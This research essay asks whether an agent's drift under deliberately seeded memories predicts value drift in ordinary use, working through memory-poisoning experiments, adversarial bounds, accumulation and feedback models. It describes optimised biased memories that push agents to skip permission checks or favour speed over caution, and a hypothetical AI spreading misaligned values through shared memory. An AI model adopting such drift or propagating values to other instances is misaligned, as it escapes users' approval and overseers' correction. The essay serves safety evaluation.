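# Does an AI agent's susceptibility to deliberate value change predict drift that nobody intends?

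## Seeded memories, natural drift and what it means to predict

Value drift is a lasting change, relative to an AI agent's starting state, in what the agent prefers or how it weighs its aims. An AI agent here is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) together with software that lets it use tools, work through long tasks and keep records. Over months of use, such an agent might come to favour speed over caution, or stop checking whether its user has approved a payment. This is called natural drift when it happens in ordinary use without anyone trying to cause it, and induced drift when an experimenter or attacker causes it on purpose.

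Induced drift is easier to study than natural drift. A researcher can write a few sentences into an agent's memory and soon measure how far its choices have moved. Natural drift may take months and many users to show up, and by then the agent is already deployed. Researchers may therefore want to use the quick test to predict natural drift. Whether that works depends on how agents remember, what the researcher measures, and what "predict" means.

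### How an agent carries information between sessions

Early language models carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as a linear sequence in which developers train it, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. Freezing a model means keeping its weights fixed while people use it. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. A frozen model with no memory attached starts every conversation in the same state.

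Many agents now learn after release, which researchers call continual learning. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort the mechanisms by where the information is stored. The most immediate place is the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools. Anything in the window can influence the next reply, and the window is cleared when the session ends.

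An external store lasts longer than the context window. The agent may write notes in a user profile or a file of working instructions and load them at the start of the next session. Or the software may keep records of past exchanges, search them when a new request comes in, and paste the closest matches into the context window. Both context windows and external stores are already widely used. The model's weights can also change in response to use, but updating them after release is still mostly a research topic.

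Pacchiardi and colleagues represent all of this as a state, z, which changes with each exchange. The response to an input x is drawn from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z stays fixed. An agent with memory can answer the same question differently in March than in January because its history has changed z in between. That history is the ordered sequence of inputs and memory entries the agent has taken in.

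An agent can overgeneralise an instruction when it writes itself a note. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent during a routine clean-up to go ahead without checking, and the agent records a rule against asking for confirmation before taking actions, without mentioning the clean-up. The researchers had 599 such notes compared with the original instructions on a five-level scale, and 93% were rated broader. An agent can also overgeneralise when it reads its memory, even if that memory is a word-for-word transcript.

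Stored text can change without any new input. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly summarise their own memory and lose detail each time, so the recorded strength of a preference changes even though the user never revised it. People can inspect an agent's notes by reading them, but they can't inspect weight updates that way.

### The seeded-memory test

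A seeded memory is an entry that an experimenter writes into an agent's persistent memory in order to change its later behaviour. A test built on such entries runs roughly like this:

1. Put a set of value-laden questions and tasks to the agent in its starting state, several times over, since the same question can draw different answers by chance.
2. Write the chosen entries into its memory.
3. Start a fresh session, so that the agent has the entries but no earlier conversation in its window.
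4. Repeat the questions and tasks.
5. Run the whole procedure again with neutral entries of the same length and style, and subtract the change they produce.

The result means little without the fifth step, because any extra text in the context window may change a model's output. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed short "memories" about the user before open-ended questions. They assigned each step of the model's written reasoning to a value category and compared the sequence with the one the model produced without memory. As checks, they used content-free filler, which should not change the sequence, and major life events such as bereavement, which should change it a lot. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, filler raised one of their two drift scores 11% above the noise of repeated runs, a difference the team could not distinguish from chance. Life events raised it by 78%.

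Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, made the neutral comparison part of their definition of drift. They wrote 105 professional tasks in which an agent must choose the settings of a software tool, and paired each with five or six memories from the user's private life that have no bearing on the job. A user who skims novels, for instance, has given no reason to pick "quick" over "comprehensive" validation before a large catalogue merge. Each task ran without memory, with neutral memories and with biased ones, and a fixed rule counted the share of critical settings that flipped from their no-memory value to a worse one. If r_n is that share under neutral memories and r_b the share under biased memories, drift is the difference:

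Δ = r_b − r_n

Across eight models r_b ran from 0.38 to 0.83, and r_n from 0.05 to 0.12.

These memories were atypical because they were optimized to cause as much drift as possible. The team used a language model to draft them, tested them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored the result and rewrote them over four attempts. The team then paired tasks with biased memories written for other tasks. After this swap, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. For at least some models, then, a good part of the effect came from tailoring the memories to the task.

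An agent's susceptibility is the amount of induced drift it shows under a stated test, so it has no single value across tests. The description of the test must include the attack budget, which is how many entries the adversary may write, of what kind and over what time. A budget may, for example, allow only harmless material, meaning inputs that neither request nor reward the bad behaviour that may follow (Liang and colleagues define a benign interaction in almost the same way). The worst case is the largest drift that any history within the budget would produce, whether or not a search finds it. It could easily exceed the figure obtained from four rounds of rewriting.

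### What counts as a change in values

The easiest way to measure an agent's values is to ask about them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both a model's "stated belief", which is its answer to a question such as whether it supports veganism, and its "behaviour", which is an action that implies a stance, such as choosing a vegan restaurant. They recorded both before and after the model took part in some activity.

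Measuring susceptibility by stated beliefs can give very different results from measuring it by behaviour. After a debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude-4-Sonnet 24.9%, but the figures for behaviour were 40.6% and 40.0%. GPT-5 was therefore more than twice as malleable in its stated beliefs, but almost equally malleable in its behaviour. Anyone who wants to rank agents by susceptibility has to choose which measure to use first.

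Forced choice falls between asking a model what it prefers and watching what it does. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat preferences as stable dispositions to choose. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the chosen one, a step most earlier studies did not require. They also had to correct for several models' strong tendency to favour an option because of its position on the page. In a before-and-after test, a change in that tendency could be mistaken for a change in values.

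*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions substantially better than the preferences it states. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the difference between stated preferences and behaviour depends on how researchers elicit those preferences. For an agent that moves money or edits code, actions should probably count most, choices with consequences somewhat less, and survey answers least.

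Value drift must also be lasting, but Geng and colleagues took their second measurement with the debate still in the context window. A model that has just processed ten rounds of argument may be accommodating the other speaker, or treating the argument as a hint about the answer the user wants. The change may disappear once the text is removed. So a changed answer within one conversation is weak evidence of value drift, however large the change.

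Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. A user pressed a claim on an agent in one chat. The experimenters then wiped the conversation and opened a new one in the same workspace, so only the agent's own notes could carry the claim over. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% where it had not. Some of that gap may reflect which claims the agents saved, since the experimenters did not assign saving at random. But on the one model where they tried it, a strong instruction not to save reduced reliance on the claim to the level of runs without a note, which is better evidence that the note causes the reliance.

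Persistence is necessary for value drift but not sufficient. A note that the user likes short answers persists, and an agent that follows it is doing its job. A note is suspicious when it affects decisions it isn't relevant to. For example, when Mao and colleagues moved the follow-up questions to a different domain, a saved claim still raised the failure rate by about twenty points.

The agent people use is the model plus its notes, so a note can change the agent's values even if the underlying model's values never moved. Deleting the note might restore the agent, but people would delete it only if they suspected it. Very long sessions also make context harder to distinguish from memory, because a context window that stays open for weeks is a kind of memory too.

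Scoring choices can also change the measured drift substantially. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tracks simulated people with assigned values, and compares each one's position in its first two conversations with its position over the complete history. Of those played by Google's small Gemma-4-E4B model, 6.4% drifted under a strict scoring scheme and 2.4% under a lenient one. Because the complete history includes the first two conversations, a change that came late would look smaller than it was.

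Value drift is different from goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate over time from its original objective, which in the paper's experiments is a goal assigned to the agent. Value drift is a change from the agent's own starting preferences. An agent could keep to its assigned goal throughout and still change how it treats everything the goal leaves open.

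### How values might change with nobody trying

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of forum posts from the research group Aether, proposes three routes to natural change.

One source of unintended drift is poor generalisation from learning on the job. Developers can choose training environments carefully, but an agent that learns while deployed learns from whatever its work rewards. Some of that work may reward bad habits, which the agent then carries into other settings.

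Another is reflection. An agent with open-ended goals has to reason about which subgoals to pursue, and if it has memory, its conclusions outlast the session. The sequence lists things that could lead the agent to reason about its highest aims too: conflicting goals, developers who ask for reflection, unfamiliar situations, and changes in its basic understanding of what exists. The result may be value systematisation, in which the agent recasts its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A new belief can have a similar effect without changing the wording of any value. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, imagines an agent that concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs. It would still aim to be helpful, harmless and honest to people, but it would act very differently.

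The remaining route is spread between instances, the copies of an agent running at the same time. If instances share a memory bank or weight updates, a value that arises in one can reach the others, and values that favour gaining influence may spread best. The routes could also compound. For example, an agent could pick up a bad habit from its work, refine it through reflection and then pass it on to other instances.

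So far, this is mostly argument. The sequence describes current models as very weak continual learners. Its fourth post, *Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety*, treats the likelihood of goal reflection as an open forecasting question and proposes experiments, such as training a model to hold conflicting goals in different contexts and then placing it in a situation where they all apply.

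The routes do show that a single seeded entry imitates little of natural drift. It can stand in for a lesson the agent learned badly, but it leaves out the rewards and reasoning that led the agent to that lesson, and anything passed between copies of the agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise treat ordinary use and adversarial manipulation as distinct pathways to the same failures, and they want test environments to include both hostile inputs and simulated ordinary users.

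### Three things "predicts" can mean

Suppose a researcher has measured an agent's susceptibility, S, and wants to know its natural drift, N, over the next year. The claim that S predicts N could mean any of the following.

- **Bound:** N is never larger than S. An agent that barely moves under attack will barely move in ordinary use. This needs the attack to cover what ordinary use can do, including many weak pushes that add up.
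- **Ranking:** agents that move more under attack also drift more in ordinary use. This is the rank prediction, and it is what a buyer choosing between two agents would want.
- **Size:** some known rule turns S into N, for instance that natural drift is a tenth of induced drift.

In an invented example, agent A changes 80 of 100 answers under attack and 2 in ordinary use, while agent B changes 30 under attack and 10 in ordinary use. For both agents, the number of changes under attack is an upper bound on the number in ordinary use. But it ranks the agents wrongly, because A changes more answers than B under attack and fewer in ordinary use. It also fails to predict the size of natural drift. The ratio of induced to natural drift is 40 to 1 for A and 3 to 1 for B, and no rule under which more susceptibility means more drift fits both.

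A buyer who chose B because of the test would have chosen the wrong agent, even though the bound was valid. A weak attack could fail in the opposite way, ranking the agents correctly but moving each one less than it drifts in ordinary use.

The claims also need different evidence. A single agent whose natural drift exceeds its measured susceptibility disproves a bound based on that measurement. Testing a ranking takes many agents, because two agents will fall into the predicted order half the time by chance. Each agent must be measured on the same questions under attack and in ordinary use. A rule that predicts the size of the drift needs the same evidence and must also hold for agents that were not used to fit it.

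## When the worst induced change bounds natural change

An attack can bound natural drift because an adversary who can feed an agent any history can also feed it one that ordinary use would have produced. So if the adversary's best choice moves the agent by at most D, no accidental history moves it further. The bound doesn't depend on a theory of why agents drift, and it covers causes that nobody has thought of yet.

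Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, make this argument for machine learning systems in general, though they write mostly about classifiers. A system that fails one time in a billion is hard to tell from one that never fails, since a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An adversary can search for the failure deliberately. If a powerful adversary tries to make the system misbehave and can't, they argue, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives a related reason to attack agents trained by reward, which is that standard testing finds their rare catastrophic failures so inefficiently that it can create a false sense of safety. Neither paper is about memory or value drift, where the argument needs extra conditions.

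### The formal version

Let D(h) be an agent's drift after history h, averaged over repeated runs. D might be the share of test questions on which the agent's choice has changed, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Let A now stand for the set of histories within the attack budget, and N for the set of histories that ordinary use can produce. The worst cases are:

W_A = the largest D(h) for any h in A

W_N = the largest D(h) for any h in N

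The bound is W_N ≤ W_A. It holds if, for every history n in N, there is a history a in A with D(a) ≥ D(n). The same a can be used for every n if that attack moves the agent at least as far as the worst natural history does.

The simplest way to meet the condition is for N to lie inside A, so that the adversary can do everything ordinary use does, but the condition can also be met without this. Suppose an adversary can write only five entries into an agent's memory, while a year of ordinary use leaves 2,000. The adversary can't reproduce that year, but the bound still holds if five well-chosen entries move the agent at least as far as any 2,000 ordinary ones. Five entries may not be enough if the small effects of ordinary entries add up over a long history.

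Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, avoid this problem by defining worst-case risk as a model's largest loss on any input that the natural data can contain. This makes A and N the same set. But they can't search that set without first knowing which inputs it contains, so they search small neighbourhoods around real examples, which can only understate the worst case. Agents pose the same difficulty, because nobody can list the histories that a year of use might produce.

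### What has to match

The bound compares two values of the same function, so anything that changes D between the test and ordinary use can break it.

One such change is a different agent. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), researchers pressured coding agents to break constraints in their standing instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini drifted most towards safety-related values, while xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 complied strictly until the pressure appealed to a safety-related value. The study covers goal drift rather than value drift, but these differences are a good reason not to use one model's result for another. A provider also needs to run a new test when it replaces the underlying model.

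The memory system matters too. Dabas and colleagues gave agents memories in two ways. In one setting, they pasted the memories straight into the context window. In the other, a language model mentioned the same facts in ordinary conversation, and memory software selected what to store and retrieve. Biased memories worsened tool choices in both settings, even when they made up only a small fraction of what the software retrieved. So some results probably carry over between memory systems that store text. The experiment didn't test agents whose weights change with use.

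The test must also measure the values that people care about in ordinary use. In the debate experiment by Geng and colleagues, Claude-4-Sonnet's behaviour changed by 15 points more than its stated beliefs, so the change in beliefs didn't limit the change in behaviour. The direction of change matters too, because an adversary who tries to make an agent reckless isn't looking for histories that make it timid, and ordinary use might produce those.

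The length of the attack may also matter. *Asymmetric Goal Drift* reports that drift grew with the number of steps an agent took, though much less consistently than it grew with pressure. If D can rise with the length of a history, an attack lasting an afternoon bounds only the drift from an afternoon of use, unless the tester has some reason to think that a short, concentrated attack changes the agent more than a long, diffuse history does.

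The attack budget is the hardest condition to satisfy, because it has to cover what happens in ordinary use but exclude attacks that would work on any agent. Carlini and colleagues note that an unconstrained attacker could flip bits in a model's weights. An attacker with the same freedom over an agent could replace its instructions, and W_A would be close to 1 for every agent. Allowing only harmless material is one way to narrow the budget, but a narrow budget may leave out things that happen all the time in use. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about the common rule that an attacker may change an image only slightly. Robustness to such changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic threats, although a lack of it almost certainly implies vulnerability to them.

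Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how serious a gap in test coverage can be. Black-box evaluation examines only a system's outputs and, according to Srivastava, implicitly treats test results as an upper limit on risk in deployment. This fails, for example, when a self-driving car's test data contain little snow, because a driver in a snowy region can learn very little from the results.

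Suppose a trigger such as snow appears in a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of real ones, and raises the expected loss by L. Suppose also that a safe and an unsafe system behave identically without it. After m random tests, no method of estimating the real risk can guarantee an average error below

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If snow appears in one test in a thousand but on every real trip, L has its largest possible value of 1, and there are 300 tests, this comes to about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. A seeded-memory test has the same weakness if its entries leave out something that ordinary users mention every day.

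### A search finds only a lower limit

Even with a perfect attack budget, an experimenter doesn't observe W_A. The experimenter tries some attacks and records the strongest result, F. Two things are then known:

F ≤ W_A

W_N ≤ W_A

Neither of them shows whether F is larger than W_N. If the strongest attack found moves an agent by 0.2, the worst possible attack would move it by 0.6, and the worst natural history would move it by 0.4, then the formal bound holds, but the measured susceptibility is only half the change that ordinary use can cause.

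Gaps between the measured worst case and the true one have misled researchers before. Uesato and colleagues attacked five published defences for image classifiers with stronger searches. Accuracy under attack fell below 10% for four of them, two of which had originally scored 75%. The earlier attacks had missed images that the classifiers would get wrong. The team calls the difference between the true worst case and the measured one a model's "obscurity" to a given attacker. Similarly, an agent that resists every seeded memory in a test may be stable, or the person writing the memories may have missed the ones that would change its values.

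F can also come out too high. If a researcher runs 200 noisy attacks and reports the biggest effect, that number is partly luck. Rerunning the winning attack on fresh samples fixes this.

Recent work on robustness treats finding the worst case as an unsolved problem. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), standard collections of attacks fall short of the worst case by an unknown amount. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) therefore limits its claims to the "evaluation worst case", the worst that a stated procedure found, and checks how quickly that figure grows as the attack gets stronger. The same check would suit seeded memories. If eight rounds of rewriting cause much more drift than four, the search was far from the worst case after four. A plateau is better evidence that the search has come close, though a search can also get stuck. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic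 Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which concerns attacks on text classifiers, recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure and not as evidence of robustness. A successful attack doesn't need this caveat because it directly demonstrates a weakness.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows the same asymmetry in a setting where the probabilities are exact. The researchers treat all possible replies to one fixed prompt as a tree that branches at each word or word fragment. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies found in any part of the tree gives a proven lower limit on the total probability of harm, even if the search was crude. An upper limit is much harder to get. They can estimate one by sampling replies, but it holds only at a chosen confidence level and only for that prompt.

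A tester only needs to find a change at least as large as the worst natural one (F ≥ W_N), even if a worse attack exists. This is probably the best reason to take a strong seeded-memory test seriously, because most ordinary histories aren't aimed at changing the agent's values. But ordinary use gets far more attempts, since a million users produce more histories in a day than a test team will try in a year.

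Skill makes up for a small number of attempts better when near misses give the attacker clues. Srivastava considers a trigger hidden at random in a fraction ε of possible inputs, with no visible effect elsewhere. A tester who makes m attempts finds it with probability at most mε, however cleverly the tester chooses them. If the trigger is in one input in 10,000, 300 attempts have at most a 3% chance of finding it. But value drift can give clues. Over four rounds, Dabas and colleagues could improve the memories they wrote because partial drift showed which drafts were working. A change that appears only after a rare combination of events would offer no such guidance.

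### What 300 failed attempts establish

When random trials show no drift, researchers can estimate an upper limit on how often it occurs. Suppose a researcher draws 300 sets of memories at random from a pool, gives each to a fresh copy of the agent, and sees no drift above a chosen threshold. If the true rate of such drift is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

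After n clean trials the limit is roughly 3/n, so the calculation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might take that as proof of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to attacks on AI models. The exact number of clean trials needed is 299 for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

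A 1% limit offers little reassurance for a widely used product, because it allows up to 10,000 of a million agents to drift past the threshold. The limit also applies only to the pool that the researcher sampled. If the pool consists of short notes written to a template, the result covers only notes of that kind, however many trials are run. The trials must also be independent, so 300 paraphrases of one memory should count as closer to one trial than to 300.

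The rule of three doesn't apply when an attacker revises each attempt based on the last, because those attempts aren't random draws. Kaur instead weighs a failed campaign of attempts by comparing how often the campaign would succeed against a susceptible agent and against a stable one. If the rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the agent is susceptible by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts testing for a one-in-a-thousand harm would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both kinds of agent, a failure doesn't help the tester tell them apart.

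Kaur's percentages are illustrations. To estimate real ones for seeded memories, researchers would have to run their attack on agents whose susceptibility they already know, such as one they have trained to adopt whatever its memory suggests.

### Histories that only one side can produce

An adversary can write memories that no user would supply. If one of these produces the worst case, the bound is valid but may be too loose to be useful. The bound was valid but loose for the invented agent that changed 80 answers under attack and 2 in ordinary use.

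Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, describe the same problem for classifiers. A worst-case measure can overstate the risk from regions so tiny that chance would effectively never land in them. Random sampling has the opposite fault and misses small regions where losses are high and the probability is not negligible. They propose a sliding scale between the two. Applied to drift, it would raise D(h) to a power q, average over natural histories, and take the q-th root:

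(average of D(h)^q)^(1/q)

At q = 1 this measure is the ordinary average drift, and as q grows it approaches the worst case. If an agent drifts by 0.8 after one history in 10,000 and by 0.01 after all the others, its average drift is about 0.01 and its worst case is 0.8, while q = 4 gives 0.08. Such a measure would be more useful than either extreme, but it requires knowing how likely each natural history is. Researchers choose that distribution themselves when they add noise to images, but nobody knows it for a year of an agent's work.

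An adversary may also be unable to reproduce some natural histories, in which case the bound may fail altogether. Alex Mallen makes a version of this point in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post about agents that share long-term memory. Mallen imagines an AI that in some contexts dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare, and occasionally leaves a note that inclines later instances towards the same concern. Over a long deployment, such notes could make this rare attitude common.

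A tester might be able to build a synthetic memory bank as large as the real one, but Mallen argues that the causal chain behind it may not be long enough. In a real bank, earlier entries influence what the agent later writes and keeps, and the tester can't simulate the cumulative selection that results. The change might also appear only in a deployment much larger than any test the budget allows.

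In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe another kind of selection that a tester would struggle to imitate. Developers correct the drift they notice, so only unnoticed drift remains. This argument and Mallen's are both speculative. Mallen reports no clear concrete examples of memetic spread, and Clymer and colleagues think their hypothesis is probably false for current agents.

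Mallen's argument also has a partial answer. A memory bank's past can affect an agent only through what it left behind. If the memory is plain text and the adversary may write all of it, the adversary may write exactly the text that a year of use would have left. The formal bound then still holds, and the tester's difficulty is finding a text as potent as the one that months of selection produced. But the bound can fail if the adversary may write only a few entries, or if the agent stores what it learns in weights that the tester can't edit.

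To get closer to real histories, testers could copy the memory of an agent that has been in use for six months and attack the copy. Mallen similarly suggests repeating audits and attacks periodically during deployment, but warns that this would take substantial resources. Even then, each test covers only the agent's history so far, and the next six months may add something new.

### When a loose bound still helps

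The looseness of the bound matters much less when the bound is low. If an adversary given wide latitude can't move an agent by more than 0.03, the worst natural drift is small whether it is 0.03 or 0.001. A high bound, such as 0.8, doesn't show that an agent will drift, because it is compatible with severe natural drift and with none.

Mallen reasons this way about AI control, a set of safeguards meant to keep a deployment safe even if the AI is working against its developers. Mallen argues that an AI working against its developers is strictly more dangerous than memetic spread, so a developer who has dealt with the first threat has dealt with the second too. This limits the harm from drift, but an agent's values could still change a great deal while the safeguards held.

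A weak attack can also easily produce a low figure. A low figure should persuade people only if the same attack changes the values of agents known to be susceptible, and if further search has stopped finding larger effects.

So far, low figures for induced change are hard to find, even with modest attacks. In tests by Dabas and colleagues, even the steadiest of the eight models drifted by at least 0.26, and a better attack could only raise that figure.

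## How many weak pushes add up over time

A year of ordinary memory entries, each shifting an agent's values slightly, may change them more than a few memories planted deliberately. The size of the total shift depends on how the small effects combine.

### Adding up the pushes

In an invented example, researchers score how an agent trades caution against speed on a 100-point scale, where a higher score means it favours speed more. A push is the change in score that one entry causes. An attacker writes five entries, each with a push of 4 points, and the agent's score rises by 20.

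In ordinary use the agent takes in n entries. Their pushes have a mean m and a standard deviation s, which is the typical distance of a push from the mean. Any two pushes have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always deviate together. If the pushes simply add, total drift has

mean = nm

variance = ns²(1 + (n − 1)r)

The square root of the variance is the spread, which describes how far apart similar agents end up after different histories.

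If 1,000 ordinary entries have a mean push of 0.05 points, an eightieth of the push from one of the attacker's entries, the average drift is 50 points. It passes the attacker's 20 points after 400 entries.

Now suppose the mean is zero, so ordinary entries push towards speed as often as towards caution. If they are also independent, with s = 0.5, most of them cancel and the spread is only about 16 points. The spread reaches 20 points after 1,600 entries.

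A correlation of only 0.01 raises the factor in brackets to about 11 and the spread to about 52 points. The spread passes 20 points after roughly 350 entries. If the totals follow a bell curve, the share of agents that end up more than 20 points above or below where they started rises from about 21% to about 70%.

Even such a weak correlation implies that all of an agent's pushes share a small common part, which here has a standard deviation of s√r, or 0.05 points. Over 1,000 entries, the rest of each push mostly cancels, but the common part adds up to about 50 points. It works like a small mean push whose direction differs between agents. A provider who looked only at the average over all its agents might therefore see no drift, even though most of them had moved a long way.

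Statisticians use the same factor, 1 + (n − 1)r, to correct for repeated measurements that resemble each other. Temkit (2026) applied it in *AMEL* to a study of language models as judges. The study had 8,387 measurements, about 133 for each test item, and a correlation of 0.066 between measurements of the same item. Temkit estimated that they carried only as much information as about 870 independent measurements.

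### Why ordinary pushes might lean the same way

An agent often works for one user or one team, whose habits affect everything it stores. If that team praises fast answers and never comments on careful ones, the agent's entries will lean the same way. The agent's own habits can have the same effect. Agents tend to broaden an instruction when they write it down, as Liang and colleagues found, so their notes lean the same way whatever the users ask for. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* describes agents that reinforce poor ways of working by repeating them. Repeated summaries might also drop the same kind of detail each time, such as the conditions attached to a permission.

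Weak pushes may also add up to less than the formula predicts. A tenth message saying that a user is in a hurry adds little to the first nine. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) models how language models learn from examples in their context, and lets evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples because related observations bring diminishing returns. If agents discount repetition this way, each related push adds less than the one before. Memory software also tends to retrieve only a few entries for each request, so 1,000 stored entries can't all affect one decision, though the few it retrieves might all lean the same way.

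### Fading

Drift can also fade. Newer notes replace old ones, and search software may rank old entries lower. If a fraction f of the accumulated drift disappears at each step, then

D(t+1) = (1 − f)D(t) + m

With fading, average drift levels off at m/f, the mean push divided by the fading rate, because at that point as much fades as arrives. If the mean push is 0.05 and the fading rate is 1%, drift levels off at 5 points instead of reaching 50. The spread also shrinks, from about 16 points to 3.5 if the pushes are independent, and from about 52 to 6 if they have a correlation of 0.01.

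In this example, natural drift eventually passes the attacker's 20 points only if each push loses less than 0.25% of its remaining effect per entry. At 0.25%, a push keeps half its effect after 277 entries. For drift to pass 20 points within the first 1,000 entries, the rate must be below about 0.22%.

Nobody seems to know which side of this line real agents fall on, and the answer probably depends on the kind of memory. A remark that the software has to search for may have little influence after a few weeks. A rule in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session may keep its full influence until someone edits it.

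### Feedback and path dependence

A change in an agent's behaviour can affect which inputs it receives next. An agent that has become faster and less careful may attract users who want fast work, and their approval then goes into its memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this loop in general terms. The agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory, and those memories shape its later decisions.

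If each point of existing drift adds g points to the next push, the equation becomes

D(t+1) = (1 − f + g)D(t) + m

As long as feedback (g) is smaller than fading (f), drift levels off at m/(f − g), where m is the mean push. With fading of 1% and a mean push of 0.05, feedback of 0.5% doubles the final level to 10 points, and feedback of 0.9% raises it to 50. With feedback of 1% or more, drift grows until it reaches the end of the scale. The outcome depends on the difference between two small numbers, so modest errors in measuring either could change the forecast from drift that levels off to drift that keeps growing.

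*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such a loop can reproduce an error. An agent stores a faulty rule and follows it, so the records of its work contain the faulty actions. When the agent later draws lessons from those records, it may infer the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the records or remove any rules the agent has since derived from them.

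The researchers compared several kinds of memory over ten rounds of updating on simulated tasks. On a set of science tasks, Meta's Llama-4-Scout succeeded 20.0% of the time when it stored only records of its work, and 7.2% when it stored rules as well. Google's Gemma-4-31B did slightly better with the rules (56.3%) than without them (51.7%). They also found associations between earlier rules and later ones, which fit the proposed loop but don't establish it. These results concern competence, but a rule about when to ask for permission could presumably renew itself in the same way.

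Feedback does not always make a conversation drift further and further. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of language models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, with each reply becoming the other model's input. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a range of style and content typical of that model and stayed within it. Repeated runs ended in similar places, even when neither copy had a side to defend. Pairing a model with a different partner changed where the conversation ended, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku influenced its partners especially strongly.

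Drift can be bounded and still end far from where it started. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's observation that when copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than the other had just used.

Feedback can also make early accidents matter. This is a form of path dependence, in which an agent's final position depends on the order of events as well as their content. Suppose an early accident puts one agent 1 point ahead of an otherwise identical one. If fading exceeds feedback by 0.5%, the gap almost disappears after 1,000 more entries. If feedback exceeds fading by 0.5%, the equation gives a gap of about 147 points after the same number of entries, which is more than the scale allows.

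Researchers can look for path dependence by pushing an agent one way and then reversing the push. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) does this with an agent that has a numerical mood, then measures the area between the mood's path down and its path back up. The area was zero when the agent carried no mood from one turn to the next, 4.36 with simple persistence, and 21.19 with the most inertia. Since the researchers programmed the inertia, the result mostly confirms that the measure works.

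Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a setup closer to ordinary memory. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini started with a self-description that stressed careful reasoning. Tallam replaced it with one that stressed decisive action, let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the replacement, and 5.4 after the original was restored, so 68% of the shift remained.

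That is good evidence that memory can preserve a change after someone has undone its visible cause, but weaker evidence of path dependence. With the edited description in place, the score was 7.0 with or without the memories. Tallam also didn't let the agent build up memories of the same users under the original description. Those memories alone might have raised the score to 5.4, in which case the order of events made no difference.

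### What a one-off attack leaves out

Researchers who write five strong entries and measure the agent immediately learn how it responds to a strong push. They don't learn the mean push or the correlation, because these depend on what users send and what the agent chooses to record. They can't observe fading because hardly any time has passed, and they can't observe feedback because they pick every input regardless of what the agent does.

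A test for fading would be fairly easy to add. A tester could feed the agent 100 neutral entries after the attack and measure the shift again. A 20-point shift would shrink to about 7 points if 1% fades per entry, and to about 18 if 0.1% does. Weak pushes may fade at a different rate from strong ones, so this would give only a first estimate. To measure feedback, the tester would have to let the agent's choices determine which tasks it gets next. Estimating the mean push and the correlation would require records of ordinary use.

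The bound would hold again if the attack budget allowed 1,000 ordinary entries, but searching over histories that long takes a lot of compute.

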